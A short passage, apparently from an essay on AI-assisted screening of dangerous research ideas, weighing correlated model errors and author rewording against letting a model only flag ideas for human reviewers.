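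That evidence concerns whether methods work. Researchers have no large collection of ideas labeled by how much harm they caused, so a model trained to judge harm would mostly learn experts' opinions, including the disagreements that Greene and colleagues found. Different models also make many of the same errors. If every laboratory used the same model, none would publish a dangerous idea because its own reviewers were unusually careless, but any dangerous idea the model missed would get through at every laboratory. Authors who could query the model freely might also reword an idea until it passed.

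It would be safer to let the model add ideas to the human reviewers' list but not clear any. The model could then catch some of what the reviewers miss, though it would also raise more false alarms. A laboratory could measure how many by including harmless ideas with known outcomes among those the model reads.
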